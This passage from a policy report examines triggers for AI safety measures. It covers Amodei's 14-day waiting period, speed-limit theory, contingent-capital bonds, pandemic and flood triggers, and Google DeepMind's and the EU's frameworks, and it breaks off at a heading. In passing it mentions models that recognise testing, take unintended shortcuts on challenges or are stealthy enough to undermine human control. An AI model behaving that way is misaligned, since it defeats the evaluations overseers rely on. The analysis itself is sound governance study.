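A waiting period starts when training ends. Nobody has to estimate the probability of a disaster or show that the model is dangerous, so it would not matter that forecasts about virology and mathematics were off by years. Because the wait applies to every model, the rule in effect accepts a false alarm for almost all of them to avoid missing a dangerous one, which is reasonable only if each wait does fairly little harm.

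Companies could still influence it somewhat. Amodei's legal version covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might divide a large improvement into several small updates and claim that none was significant. It might also use an unfinished version of a model for research before training officially ends. A law could prevent both by covering unfinished versions and adding up the improvements since the last wait. Auditors would also need to check what the model was doing, as with the nine-month rule.

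How much anyone can learn during the wait depends on its length. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra after a few days of tests, so 14 days may be enough for automated tests. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gave novices eight weeks, which would fit into 60 days only if the organisers recruited everyone beforehand and analysed the results almost at once.

Amodei, as quoted by Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*, argues that the 14-day wait prevents a new model from immediately starting to improve the next one and gives researchers more time to study the new model first. He accepts that the wait is much shorter than the one he recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap as a sign of investor pressure to keep releasing models.

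The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer badly inadequate. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that it would take six more generations of Claude to reach a point where Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. He also assumed that no other progress would take place during the 14-day waits. Six waits would then delay that point by 84 days.

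In practice, research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the delays with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
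| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for 60 days |

The estimates are uncertain, and their rough agreement does not independently support them because they come from the same model. Even so, neither waiting period is close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland calculates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. The company used the time to find and fix security problems, a benefit that Lifland's calculation does not include.

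Häggström's deeper objection is moral. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or prevent that, whatever its competitors do. Amodei wants the longer wait to apply to everyone. They disagree partly about how much one company's restraint would achieve. If a rival is only three months behind and does not stop, a company that halts alone delays the danger by about three months, unless its example persuades others. But this argument cannot explain the choice of 14 days over, say, 30, and Anthropic has not tied the length to any finding about how long researchers need to study a new model. The experiment may be most useful for showing whether auditors can enforce such a rule at all.

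### The theory of speed limits

Economic theory gives some support to slowing down without proof of danger. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that chooses how far to scale up a technology that may be good or harmful. Society can learn about the technology by scaling it up and watching the effects, or by waiting while researchers study it at its present scale. Scaling up cannot be undone, but waiting delays any benefits.

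An invented example shows why a company might move too fast. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being good. If it is good, society gains 10 a year for two years. If it is harmful, society loses 30 a year, but the company bears only 10 of that loss. After a year, everyone will know whether it is good or harmful.

| Choice | Expected value to society | Expected value to the company |
|---|---|---|
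| Scale up now | 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4 | 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20 = 12 |
| Wait a year, then scale up only if it is good | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |

Society does better by waiting, but the company prefers to go ahead. A regulator can solve this by forbidding the company to scale up in the first year and lifting the ban if the news is good. An *adaptive speed limit* generalises this by setting the highest permitted scale at each date and changing it as the regulator learns more. The company pays no penalty below the limit and may go as slowly as it likes.

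The company may know more than the regulator, but the limit does not depend on what it reports. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the company is always at least as keen to take risks as society is. If it chooses to go slower than the limit, it must have learned something worrying, and its caution is good for society too. If it has learned that the technology is safe, it must still obey the same limit as other companies. That wastes some benefits, but it also means a company gains nothing by falsely claiming that the technology is safe.

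The first of Koh and Sanguanmoo's two results is that an adaptive speed limit gives society the best average outcome over good and harmful technologies that can be guaranteed whatever the company knows and whichever of the model's risk-loving preferences it has. No other rule can guarantee more, because the company might know no more than the regulator. In that case, the regulator could do no better than choose the pace directly, and the limit is set at exactly that pace. The harder part of the proof shows that society is never worse off than this if the company is better informed or has different preferences.

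The second result applies when the technology has a finite number of possible scales. Among the rules with this guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit never gives the regulator a reason to replace it later, so a company gains nothing by waiting for the regulator to give in. Many other rules look good beforehand but become unattractive once the company has acted, as in Frankel and Kartik's model.

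These theorems support a type of rule but don't establish how fast the technology should be scaled up. To set the limit, the regulator must still forecast how likely the technology is to be dangerous and how much harm it would do. In the example, if the chance that the technology is good rises from 80% to 90%, scaling up at once is worth 12 to society and waiting is worth 9, so the regulator should impose no limit. The model assumes that the regulator can measure the scale of the technology and that the company cannot distort what the regulator learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

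A fixed 14-day wait is only loosely related to their rule. It limits how soon a company can use a new model for research, but not how much more capable that model may be, so progress could still speed up if each generation improved by more than the last. The wait also stays the same whatever researchers discover during it. The version Amodei proposes for law is closer to their rule, because an agency could lengthen the wait after a worrying result. But that discretion would also give companies a reason to lobby the agency.

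## Bank bonds and disaster funds with forward-looking, observed or double triggers

Banks, insurers and aid agencies have tied money to triggers for years. Some triggers use observed figures, such as a bank's capital or a count of deaths. Others use forward-looking signals, such as share prices or river forecasts, and a few combine two signals.

### Accounting ratios and share prices

After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, banks began issuing *contingent capital*, bonds that turn into shares or become worthless when the bank gets into trouble. This cuts the bank's debts, and investors bear losses that taxpayers might otherwise have to cover.

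Most early bonds had evidence triggers based on accounting ratios. For example, a bond that Lloyds issued in 2009 would convert into shares if the bank's core capital fell to 5% of its risk-weighted assets (loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more). Sundaresan and Wang (2010), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with Market Trigger*, object that such ratios are backward-looking and gave no warning at many troubled banks before the crisis. Managers can also manipulate them. Lehman Brothers did so with "Repo 105", a way of booking short-term loans as sales to make its debts look smaller.

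If people decide when a bond converts, managers may hold out for a bailout, and regulators may hesitate because of political pressure or fear of a false alarm. Several economists recommended using the bank's share price as the trigger because it falls as soon as investors expect losses, but by late 2011 no bank had issued a bond with a share-price trigger.

The bond's conversion depends on the share price, but the share price also depends on whether investors expect the bond to convert. Suppose a bank has 10 shares, owes 80 to ordinary lenders and owes 10 to holders of contingent capital, which must convert into new shares once the share price falls to 1. The prices below follow from Sundaresan and Wang's formulas.

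| New shares for bondholders | Value of the bank's assets | Share price without conversion | Share price with conversion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 106 | 1.60 | 0.87 | Two possible prices |
| 10 | 106 | 1.60 | 1.30 | One price, 1.60 |
| 5 | 98 | 0.80 | 1.20 | No stable price |

With 20 new shares, either expectation can come true. If investors expect no conversion, the price stays at 1.60 and the bond does not convert. If they expect conversion, the price falls to 0.87 and the bond converts. Bondholders would then own shares worth about 17 instead of a debt of 10, so they have a reason to push the price down, while existing shareholders have a reason to hold it up. With 5 new shares, neither expectation can come true. If investors expect no conversion, the price is 0.80, which triggers conversion. If they expect conversion, the price is 1.20, which rules it out.

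Sundaresan and Wang concluded that there is a single stable price only if conversion transfers no value between shareholders and bondholders, as with 10 new shares. But then conversion cannot punish shareholders for letting the bank take too much risk, and that punishment was one of the attractions of these bonds.

That conclusion was too strong. In *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019) found an error in a theorem that Sundaresan and Wang published in 2015. If investors trade continuously and the value of the bank's assets never jumps, terms that penalise shareholders can still produce a single price. But real asset values sometimes jump, and even when there is a single correct price, someone can distort the market price for a while, as the experiments with prediction markets showed.

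*Contingent capital with a dual price trigger* (McDonald, 2013) examines a bond that converts only if the bank's share price and an index of financial companies are both low. The bond protects banks in a general crisis but lets a badly run bank fail in normal times. It should also be harder to manipulate in normal times, since pushing down one bank's shares is not enough to trigger conversion. That protection disappears in a crisis, when the index is already low and panic makes a single bank's shares easiest to push down. Both signals also come from the same stock market, so they may be wrong at the same time.

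### Credit Suisse in March 2023

Credit Suisse had issued AT1 bonds, a type of contingent capital. The bonds would become worthless if either its main capital ratio fell below 7% or a "viability event" occurred, such as extraordinary government support.

Credit Suisse's customers began withdrawing large sums in October 2022, and the bank lost more than 7 billion Swiss francs that year. In March 2023, after two American banks failed, its share price fell by more than 30% within days. On 19 March, the Swiss authorities announced that its rival UBS would take it over. Yet the Swiss National Bank's *Financial Stability Report 2023* shows that Credit Suisse was still reporting a capital ratio of about 14%, twice the bonds' 7% trigger and well above the 9.3% that Swiss rules required. With risk-weighted assets of 244 billion francs, it would have had to lose about another 17 billion to reach the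 trigger.

The regulator, FINMA, ordered the bank to write off the bonds, which had a face value of about 16 billion francs. This raised the bank's capital ratio to 20.3% at the end of the quarter, higher than at any time before its rescue.

The ratio measured the capital the bank had already recorded, while customers worried about its future profits and whether it could carry out its restructuring. Some of that capital also depended on optimistic assumptions, including deferred tax assets, which are future tax savings that a bank can use only if it makes profits. When Credit Suisse wrote down these assets in October 2022, the loss offset about half of the 4 billion francs it was planning to raise from shareholders.

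Regulators had also made Credit Suisse's capital figures look better. Risk.net's *Swiss report fingers Finma on Credit Suisse capital ratio* reports that a parliamentary inquiry found the bank would have breached minimum requirements in 2022 without a regulatory "filter". The inquiry's press release, *Lessons from the Credit Suisse crisis* (Swiss Parliament, 2024), mainly blames years of mismanagement and finds that no misconduct by the authorities caused the crisis. An observed figure can therefore mislead even when nobody falsifies it, because someone has to decide what it includes.

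Credit Suisse could have acted earlier by cancelling interest on the bonds, which would have saved about a billion francs a year. It kept paying; stopping might have frightened investors and made borrowing more expensive. The Swiss National Bank concluded that regulatory ratios "may delay corrective action", and later recommended that such bonds convert earlier, as Business Recorder reported.

A share-price trigger would probably have fired earlier, but McDonald's design might not have. Other banks were under stress too, but Credit Suisse's troubles were mostly specific to it. His design would let such a bank fail, whereas the Swiss authorities believed Credit Suisse's failure would seriously harm the country's economy and global financial stability.

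The parties still dispute whether the condition that triggered the write-off was met. FINMA (2023) said that emergency loans with a government guarantee met the terms of the contract. In October 2025, the Swiss Federal Administrative Court disagreed, in a case with about 3,000 complainants. Its *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025) explains that the loans provided cash, not capital, and that the bank still had enough capital, so no viability event had occurred. Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) reported on 22 October 2026, more than three years after the write-off, that the bond case was still pending at the Federal Supreme Court. A fallback that depends on words such as "viability" can cover cases the ratio misses, but it is open to this kind of dispute.

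### Pandemic insurance that waited for deaths

The World Bank set up its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility after the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, when governments had struggled to raise money quickly. From July 2017, the facility included insurance under which investors and insurers would pay up to $425 million if a large outbreak spread through poor countries, with a maximum of $195.84 million for a coronavirus.

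The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus payout, all of which had to hold:

- at least 250 cases, with more than 20% of all cases confirmed
- at least 250 deaths in countries eligible for World Bank lending
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- exponential growth in cases in the eligible countries

An outside firm, AIR Worldwide, checked whether the bonds' payout conditions were met. According to the trade publication Artemis, COVID-19 met the 12-week condition on 23 March 2020, when case and death counts were already far above the required levels. On 9 April the bonds had still not paid out because AIR had not found exponential growth in the eligible countries. Gulf Times reported that more than 100,000 people had died worldwide.

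In its next report, dated 16 April, AIR found that the growth condition had first been met on 31 March. Much of the delay came from the check itself, because AIR needed data from two consecutive weeks and then took three days to publish. On 27 April the facility allocated the full $195.84 million to 64 countries. The last of the money reached them by 30 September, nine months after the outbreak began.

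The World Bank points out that only 0.62% of reported cases were in the world's poorest countries when the insurance paid out. This is a fair defence, although countries that tested few people would also have reported few cases. However, the rules did not allow countries to spend the money on preparedness, and a country with no cases could not receive any. The rules also prevented any payout in the first 12 weeks of an outbreak, however alarming it was.

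The strict conditions gave investors a risk they could price and kept small outbreaks from using up the money. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums, or about 8 cents a year for each dollar of cover, and a more sensitive trigger would presumably have cost more. The facility also had a separate cash fund, which could send money within days of a committee's approval. The fund provided $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and 2019. The World Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020.

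### Bangladesh's two flood forecasts

In the same year, the official United Nations plan *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020) set aside $5.34 million from a UN emergency fund to try acting before severe floods on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. The fund approved the plan on 26 June, eight days before the first trigger fired.

| | Readiness trigger | Activation trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Global flood model, 10 days ahead | National flood model, 5 days ahead |
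| Threshold | More than a 50% chance of flow above 100,000 cubic metres a second over three days | Water 0.85 metres above the government's danger level |
| Date it fired | 4 July 2020 | 11 July 2020 |
| Time until the river crossed the activation level | 10 days | 3 days |
| What it allowed | Agencies received the money and could spend it on preparation | Agencies could use all of it, including for payments to households |

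Both triggers were forecasts, and under the plan the agencies had to do more only as the flood came closer and the forecast became more specific. The fund released the money within four hours of the readiness trigger. *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* (Hassan, 2021) found that the river crossed the activation level on 14 July, a day earlier than the national model had predicted.

Three days would be too short for many kinds of aid, so the planners relied heavily on cash. The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) sent 4,500 taka (about $53) by mobile phone to more than 23,000 very poor households, roughly what a household spends on food in two weeks, according to the Center for Global Development. Some received it up to four days before severe flooding, 100 days earlier than WFP's aid had arrived in 2019. WFP's *Acting Before a Flood to Protect the Most Vulnerable* reports that an outside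 evaluation found better food security and smaller losses of property. The whole scheme directly reached 321,715 people, fewer than the 390,000 planned, according to Anticipation Hub's *Bangladesh Rapid Response*.

Consultations with residents suggested that people leave their homes when the water is about a metre above the danger level, because it then covers their floors. The national model's five-day forecasts were typically wrong by 15 to 30 centimetres, so the designers set the activation trigger 15 centimetres below that level as a small safety buffer.

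On 4 July the global model predicted a severe flood, while the national model predicted that the water would fall over the next five days. If the scheme had required both models to predict a severe flood before releasing anything, the agencies would have lost a week of preparation.

Hassan also checked how the triggers would have worked since 1987. The global model would have fired the readiness trigger in five of those years, but the water reached the activation level in only two of them. The water also reached that level in three years when the readiness trigger would not have fired, so a scheme that required readiness first would have missed three of the five floods. The 2020 plan avoided this by letting the activation trigger release the money on its own. The scheme was triggered again in July 2024, four days before a flood, and ReliefWeb's *Anticipatory Action Activation Bangladesh,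 July 2024* describes this as the largest early response yet to a fast-moving hazard.

### Requiring both signals or accepting either

The same choice arises for AI. Suppose that a forecast catches 80% of dangerous models in time and gives a false alarm for 20% of safe ones, while a test catches 50% and gives a false alarm for 5%. If the signals are independent among dangerous models and among safe ones, and catch a danger with probabilities a and b, then

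both catch it: a × b

at least one catches it: 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

The same formulas give the false alarms. The last two columns assume 100 dangerous models and 900 safe ones.

| Rule | Dangers caught | False alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast alone | 80% | 20% | 80 | 180 |
| Test alone | 50% | 5% | 50 | 45 |
| Both required | 40% | 1% | 40 | 9 |
| Either suffices | 90% | 24% | 90 | 216 |

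The best rule depends on how bad a missed alarm is compared with a false one. With these numbers, requiring both the forecast and the test is best if a missed alarm is less than 3.6 times as bad as a false one, and accepting either is best above about 4.3 times. The test alone is best in the narrow range between, and the forecast alone is never best. If only 1% of models are dangerous, false alarms matter more, and accepting either is best only when a missed alarm is at least 47 times as bad as a false one.

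Assuming independence is generous, because a forecaster and a tester who both rely on the developer's records may overlook the same danger. In the extreme case, the forecast catches every danger that the test does. Requiring both then catches 50% of dangers, the same as the test alone, and accepting either catches 80%, the same as the forecast alone.

A rule that requires both signals also has to wait for the later one. In the earlier invented case, it would fire only with the test in month 8, five months too late, even though the forecast came in time. The pandemic insurance had the same weakness, because its growth check delayed the payout after the other conditions had been met. Adding conditions also makes a rule miss more real emergencies. If six independent conditions each hold in 90% of real emergencies, all six hold in only 53%.

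### Who wants the trigger to fire

| Aim of the interested party | Both signals required | Either signal suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent action | Suppress one | Suppress both |
| Force action | Set off both | Set off one |

Suppose a developer could lower a forecast for $50,000 and secretly weaken a test for $5 million. If the rule requires both signals, the developer can block action by lowering the forecast for $50,000. If either signal is enough to trigger action, the developer must suppress both, which costs $5.05 million. However, a rival that wants to stop the developer may be able to raise the forecast cheaply but has no access to the test. Requiring both signals prevents the rival from triggering action by raising the forecast alone.

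The developer usually has more money at stake and better access to both signals, which favours letting either one trigger the safeguard. Credit Suisse's bonds show the benefit, since a capital ratio that made the bank look healthier than it was could not block the write-off on its own. But if a forecast alone can force a long pause, rivals can easily use it to harm the developer, and an honest mistake also becomes very expensive.

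### Cheap steps on a forecast, costly steps on evidence

A staged trigger, like the one in OpenAI's framework, sets different rules for different actions. A forecast can trigger steps that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as extra tests or hiring security staff, while a pause or a ban on release requires evidence. Google DeepMind's rules and the EU's code of practice also combine signals.

Staging also helps with timing. Suppose that five of the nine months of safeguard work in the invented case are cheap preparation. If the forecast in month 2 starts that work, the company finishes it in month 7. When the unchanged test fires in month 8, only four months of work remain, so the safeguards are ready in month 12, just in time.

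The costly stage should not require an earlier forecast of danger. With the invented error rates, the test catches 50 of the 100 dangerous models, but the forecast misses 10 of these. A rule that acted on the test only after a forecast would leave all 10 without a response, much as a strict version of the Bangladesh scheme would have done for three floods. If the test alone can trigger the costly stage, the company still responds to those 10, though more slowly. The forecast correctly flags another 40 dangerous models that the test misses, so the company prepares but never takes the costly step. A very high forecast could trigger stronger measures in such cases, but that would again reward people for manipulating the forecast.

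### Money that an AI-enabled cyberattack would release

*Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, an April 2026 essay by a forecaster at Sentinel, which watches for large-scale catastrophes, proposed a similar scheme for AI. In its example, a funder commits to releasing $100 million once an AI-enabled cyberattack causes more than $1 billion in damage. As with Karnofsky's if-then commitments, sceptics can sign up too, since the money is not released if no attack comes. The funder could also release the money earlier, when a trusted forecast of such an attack reaches 5%, 50% or 75%.

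The choice of threshold limits how likely a forecast trigger is to fire. Suppose a well-calibrated forecast currently gives a 2% chance of such an attack before a deadline. The chance that the forecast ever reaches 50% is then at most 4%, because half of those cases would end in an attack, and half of 4% is already the full 2%. By the same reasoning, the chance of reaching 5% is at most 40%, and the chance of reaching 75% is less than 3%.

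Releasing the whole $100 million at 5% would therefore cost up to $40 million on average. A staged version could release $5 million at 5% for plans and contracts with emergency teams, $45 million at 50% and the rest after an attack. This would cost less than $5 million on average, but if a sudden attack came before the forecast reached 50%, most of the money would arrive only afterwards.

Organisations that expect to receive this money want the trigger to fire, unlike a developer facing a pause. According to the essay, people could slant forecasts by asking leading questions or picking sympathetic forecasters, and experiments with live markets found that moving a thinly traded price can cost very little. The damage condition is harder to fake but could be slow to confirm, because investigators would have to add up losses across many victims and decide whether AI had enabled the attack. The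 funder would need to define "enabled" beforehand to avoid a dispute like the one over Credit Suisse's bonds.

The essay also suggests insurance against AI catastrophes, at perhaps 5 cents per dollar of cover. If that is a yearly price, it is somewhat cheaper than the pandemic insurance was. Insurers would find AI catastrophes much harder to price than pandemics, so 5 cents may be too low.

### How AI differs from a river

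Hassan could check the triggers against past floods using 55 years of water levels from one measuring station on the Jamuna. Nobody can do this for dangerous AI models, so the 80% and 50% in the example above are invented. Even for the river, the history since 1987 contains just five readiness triggers. Two of the five were successes, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 5% and 85%.

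Old records can also mislead. The estimated level of a one-in-ten-year flood is 20 centimetres higher when based on water levels since 1991 than when based on the full record, perhaps because of climate change or silt in the river. In AI, each new generation of models can change how a test score relates to danger, so a threshold may become outdated within months.

Sending out flood aid does not make the Jamuna rise faster, and few people would gain by hiding a flood. AI developers, however, can choose when to test a model and what to record, and models may recognise that they are being tested. Error rates measured before an AI trigger takes effect may therefore not hold afterwards. This makes AI triggers more like those for contingent capital, where investors' expectations about the trigger affect the price that the trigger depends on.

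A false alarm also does less harm in the Bangladesh scheme. If the flood never comes, poor families still have $53 they can use, whereas a needless pause could cost an AI company millions of dollars a day. The scheme is therefore a better model for preparing early than for halting AI development.

The essay *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* points out that if defenders make biological weapons less attractive, an attacker may choose something else. A fund tied to one named threat would then pay out nothing. The essay therefore recommends also spending on rapid response, since teams that can handle unfamiliar emergencies remain useful when an attacker changes plans.

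## Google DeepMind's early-warning tests and the EU code of practice

Google DeepMind's safety framework and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both combine tests of existing models with judgements about what later models will be able to do. Google wrote its framework for its own use. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission, and AI companies can sign it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

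### Critical levels and alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, is built around *critical capability levels*. Each level is the smallest set of capabilities with which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. Google has set levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. For example, a model reaches the cyber level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

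Google tests for these capabilities with "early warning evaluations", which are based on specific threats. It sets an *alert threshold* "marginally earlier" than each critical level, leaving a safety buffer so that a model cannot reach the critical level unnoticed between two full rounds of tests.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google must assess how far the model is from the critical level and draw up a response plan. Most plans will include safeguards. But if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, the plan may be just to move the alert threshold.

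Before releasing a model at the critical level, Google must add safeguards, write a safety case and get approval from an internal governance body. It also recommends a level of security for the model's weights. Google may wait until a model reaches the critical level to choose the specific safeguards, which leaves the "then" part as open as it was for OpenAI's Astra. It may also judge that a release adds little risk if other companies already offer similar models with few safeguards. OpenAI's escape clause requires a public acknowledgement in such a case, but Google's framework does not.

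Version 3.1 of the framework added "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers CBRN weapons, and another covers models that might be stealthy enough to undermine human control. These levels require safeguards in proportion to the risk, but not a safety case. A review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the earlier tracking but finds the line between "significant" and "severe" vague. The framework gives no number of deaths or amount of damage for either term, whereas California's SB 53 gives both figures.

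### How wide the margin is

According to the critique *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, Google's first framework, from May 2024, called for a buffer of at least six times in effective compute, with new tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

With these numbers, a model that narrowly missed the alert threshold could grow sixfold before the next test, using up the whole buffer and reaching the critical level. The three-month rule was more cautious, because fine-tuning would have to improve a model at a rate of almost 1,300-fold a year (6⁴) to cross a sixfold buffer in three months.

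A buffer also has to leave time for the response. If tests are T years apart, the earlier formula for the buffer (with growth of g a year and R years to build safeguards) becomes

buffer ≥ gᵀ⁺ᴿ.

If tests run every six months and safeguards take nine months of work, fourfold annual growth requires a buffer of about 5.7 times, so the original sixfold margin is just enough. Sixteenfold annual growth requires a buffer of 32 times.

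In 2024, Google also had a fairly clear rule for what to do if the buffer proved too small. If a model reached the thresholds before its safeguards were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests. The current framework includes neither the sixfold figure nor an explicit promise to pause development, though it still treats adequate security as a condition for developing a dangerous model further.

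Google now adjusts the buffer by judgement. It may test more often or move an alert threshold if the rate of progress suggests the buffer is no longer adequate. This requires a forecast of how much models will improve before the next assessment, but the framework does not state one, so outsiders cannot tell how much improvement the buffer allows for. Anthropic's similar move from a fixed buffer to informal estimates has the same drawback.

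### Which Gemini models reached an alert

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the alerts up to November 2025. ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* covers the model card for the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Model | Alert reached | Result | What Google did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Cyber | Solved 6 of 12 hard challenges | Confirmed that it was below the critical level |
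| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (2025) | Cyber and CBRN | Google could not at first rule out the critical CBRN level | Placed it below that level after further analysis |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Cyber | Solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, but none of 13 more realistic ones | Released it with cyber and CBRN safeguards |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | Cyber | Below the critical level | Released it |

After Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold, Google said that revisions in the next few months might reach the critical level and that it had sped up its work on safeguards. The alert therefore served its purpose as a first stage. The preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro was available by May 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro was still below the critical level in November, so the alert came at least about six months before that level was reached.

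The hard challenges test single steps of an attack, such as writing a program that exploits a known software flaw. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro up to 75 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would have a 53% chance of solving a challenge in 75 attempts. This makes the test sensitive, which suits an early warning, but a score of 11 out of 12 does not mean that the model can perform these steps reliably. Google also counted two challenges that the model solved through unintended shortcuts, because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly.

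Every model in the table reached the cyber alert, so the alert no longer shows whether models are getting closer to the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly twice as many hard challenges as its predecessor, but the formal result was the same. A second alert set closer to the critical level would have distinguished the two models.

Google has handled its newest models more cautiously. On 30 September 2026, it withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Selected cyber defenders got the model first (Kovacs, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, 2026). Four weeks later, Google also released the newer Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber defenders first, according to Constantin (*Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, 2026).

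Early access gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers can use the same model. But the framework also allows Google to release a model to a small group of trusted testers without a full assessment, if the governance body accepts the remaining risk. Google can therefore restrict a release before running the test that would justify the restriction. This is sensible when the restriction has few downsides and Google can easily lift it.

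Unlike Google's other critical levels, the one for accelerating AI research requires that people have already used the model to speed up AI development and that progress has become substantially faster than before. Any advance warning therefore has to come from the alert threshold. Anthropic, by contrast, can declare its research threshold met when it expects an acceleration, and it did so in November. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, though AI is automating some parts of it.

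### When the provider changes the test

Google built the 13 realistic cyber challenges because it expected the old ones to become too easy for Gemini models. Each simulates a whole attack, in which the model has to break in, explore the network and break in again. The change was reasonable, since a full attack is much closer to the danger that the critical level describes. But it also shows the problem that Karnofsky wanted his "limit evals" to solve: a company can introduce a harder test whenever a model passes one. Google did not publish the score on the new challenges that would count as reaching the critical level. Its experts decide what counts after reviewing the results.

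The change in biology is harder to assess. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the CBRN alert under the old framework, but Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under the new one, which took effect in September 2025. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on a laboratory biology benchmark, and its score on the Virology Capabilities Test showed no statistically significant change, so it was not clearly weaker. But the method had changed, and it now gives more weight to the harm a model would add in the real world and less to its capabilities alone.

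Google had some evidence for this change. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro found that it mostly saved time and left out details a novice would need. Google also considered early results, probably from the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no clear benefit from AI. Google kept its CBRN safeguards even though the alert no longer required them, so the new threshold did not make this release less protected.

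Still, Google redefined its alert threshold after a model had reached it, and the next model, Gemini 3 Pro, did not reach the new one. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference came from better science. Google could have answered this by reporting whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the old threshold.

### The tiers and estimates in the EU code

The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), dated 10 July 2025, covers models that pose "systemic risk". AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) explains that these are currently defined as models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Training compute therefore determines which models the chapter covers, but mostly not what their providers must do.

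Measure 4.1 requires each provider to define "systemic risk tiers" for four kinds of risk: CBRN weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The tiers play the same role as Google's critical levels. They must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be higher than any the provider's model has reached. The provider also describes in advance which safeguards each tier would require.

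| Signal | Measure | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of when it will exceed the highest tier reached | 1.1 | Put the estimate in its framework, with reasons |
| Trigger point during development | 1.2 | Run lighter tests, and look more closely if the results call for it |
| Risk that is unacceptable after adding a safety margin | 4.1 and 4.2 | Hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess it again |
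| Risk that will foreseeably soon be unacceptable | 4.2 | Take measures to keep the risk acceptable before going on |
| Serious incident | 9.3 | Report it within 2 to 15 days |

The timeline estimate is a forecast. The provider estimates when it can "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The provider makes the estimate itself and may, but need not, take into account aggregate forecasts, surveys and estimates made with other providers.

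The estimate alone triggers no safeguard. If a provider predicts that it will exceed a tier in three months, Measure 1.1 only requires it to record and justify the prediction. The estimate is a planning aid, much like the company predictions in Karnofsky's scheme. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the code, likewise covers the estimates under risk assessment and safeguards in a separate part.

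Measure 4.2 contains a vague forecast trigger. A provider must act if a model's risks are unacceptable or if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that they soon will be. A model can reach a new tier without its risks becoming unacceptable if the right safeguards are ready. But a provider that expects a model in training to reach the tier in four months, and needs nine months to build the safeguards, would have trouble arguing that it could not foresee the problem. The measure does not define "soon" or set a probability, and it leaves the judgement to the provider.

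The trigger points in Measure 1.2 are simpler. During development, the provider carries out "lighter-touch model evaluations", such as automated tests, at points it has set in advance. It can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access. The points determine when the provider must evaluate the model, so it can comply without forecasting danger. It must then complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market.

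The code sets no minimum size for the safety margin in Measure 4.1, but the margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, weak elicitation and people getting around the safeguards. The provider must also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. This is useful because a company whose earlier assessments were too optimistic should then widen its margin.

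### Two to fifteen days

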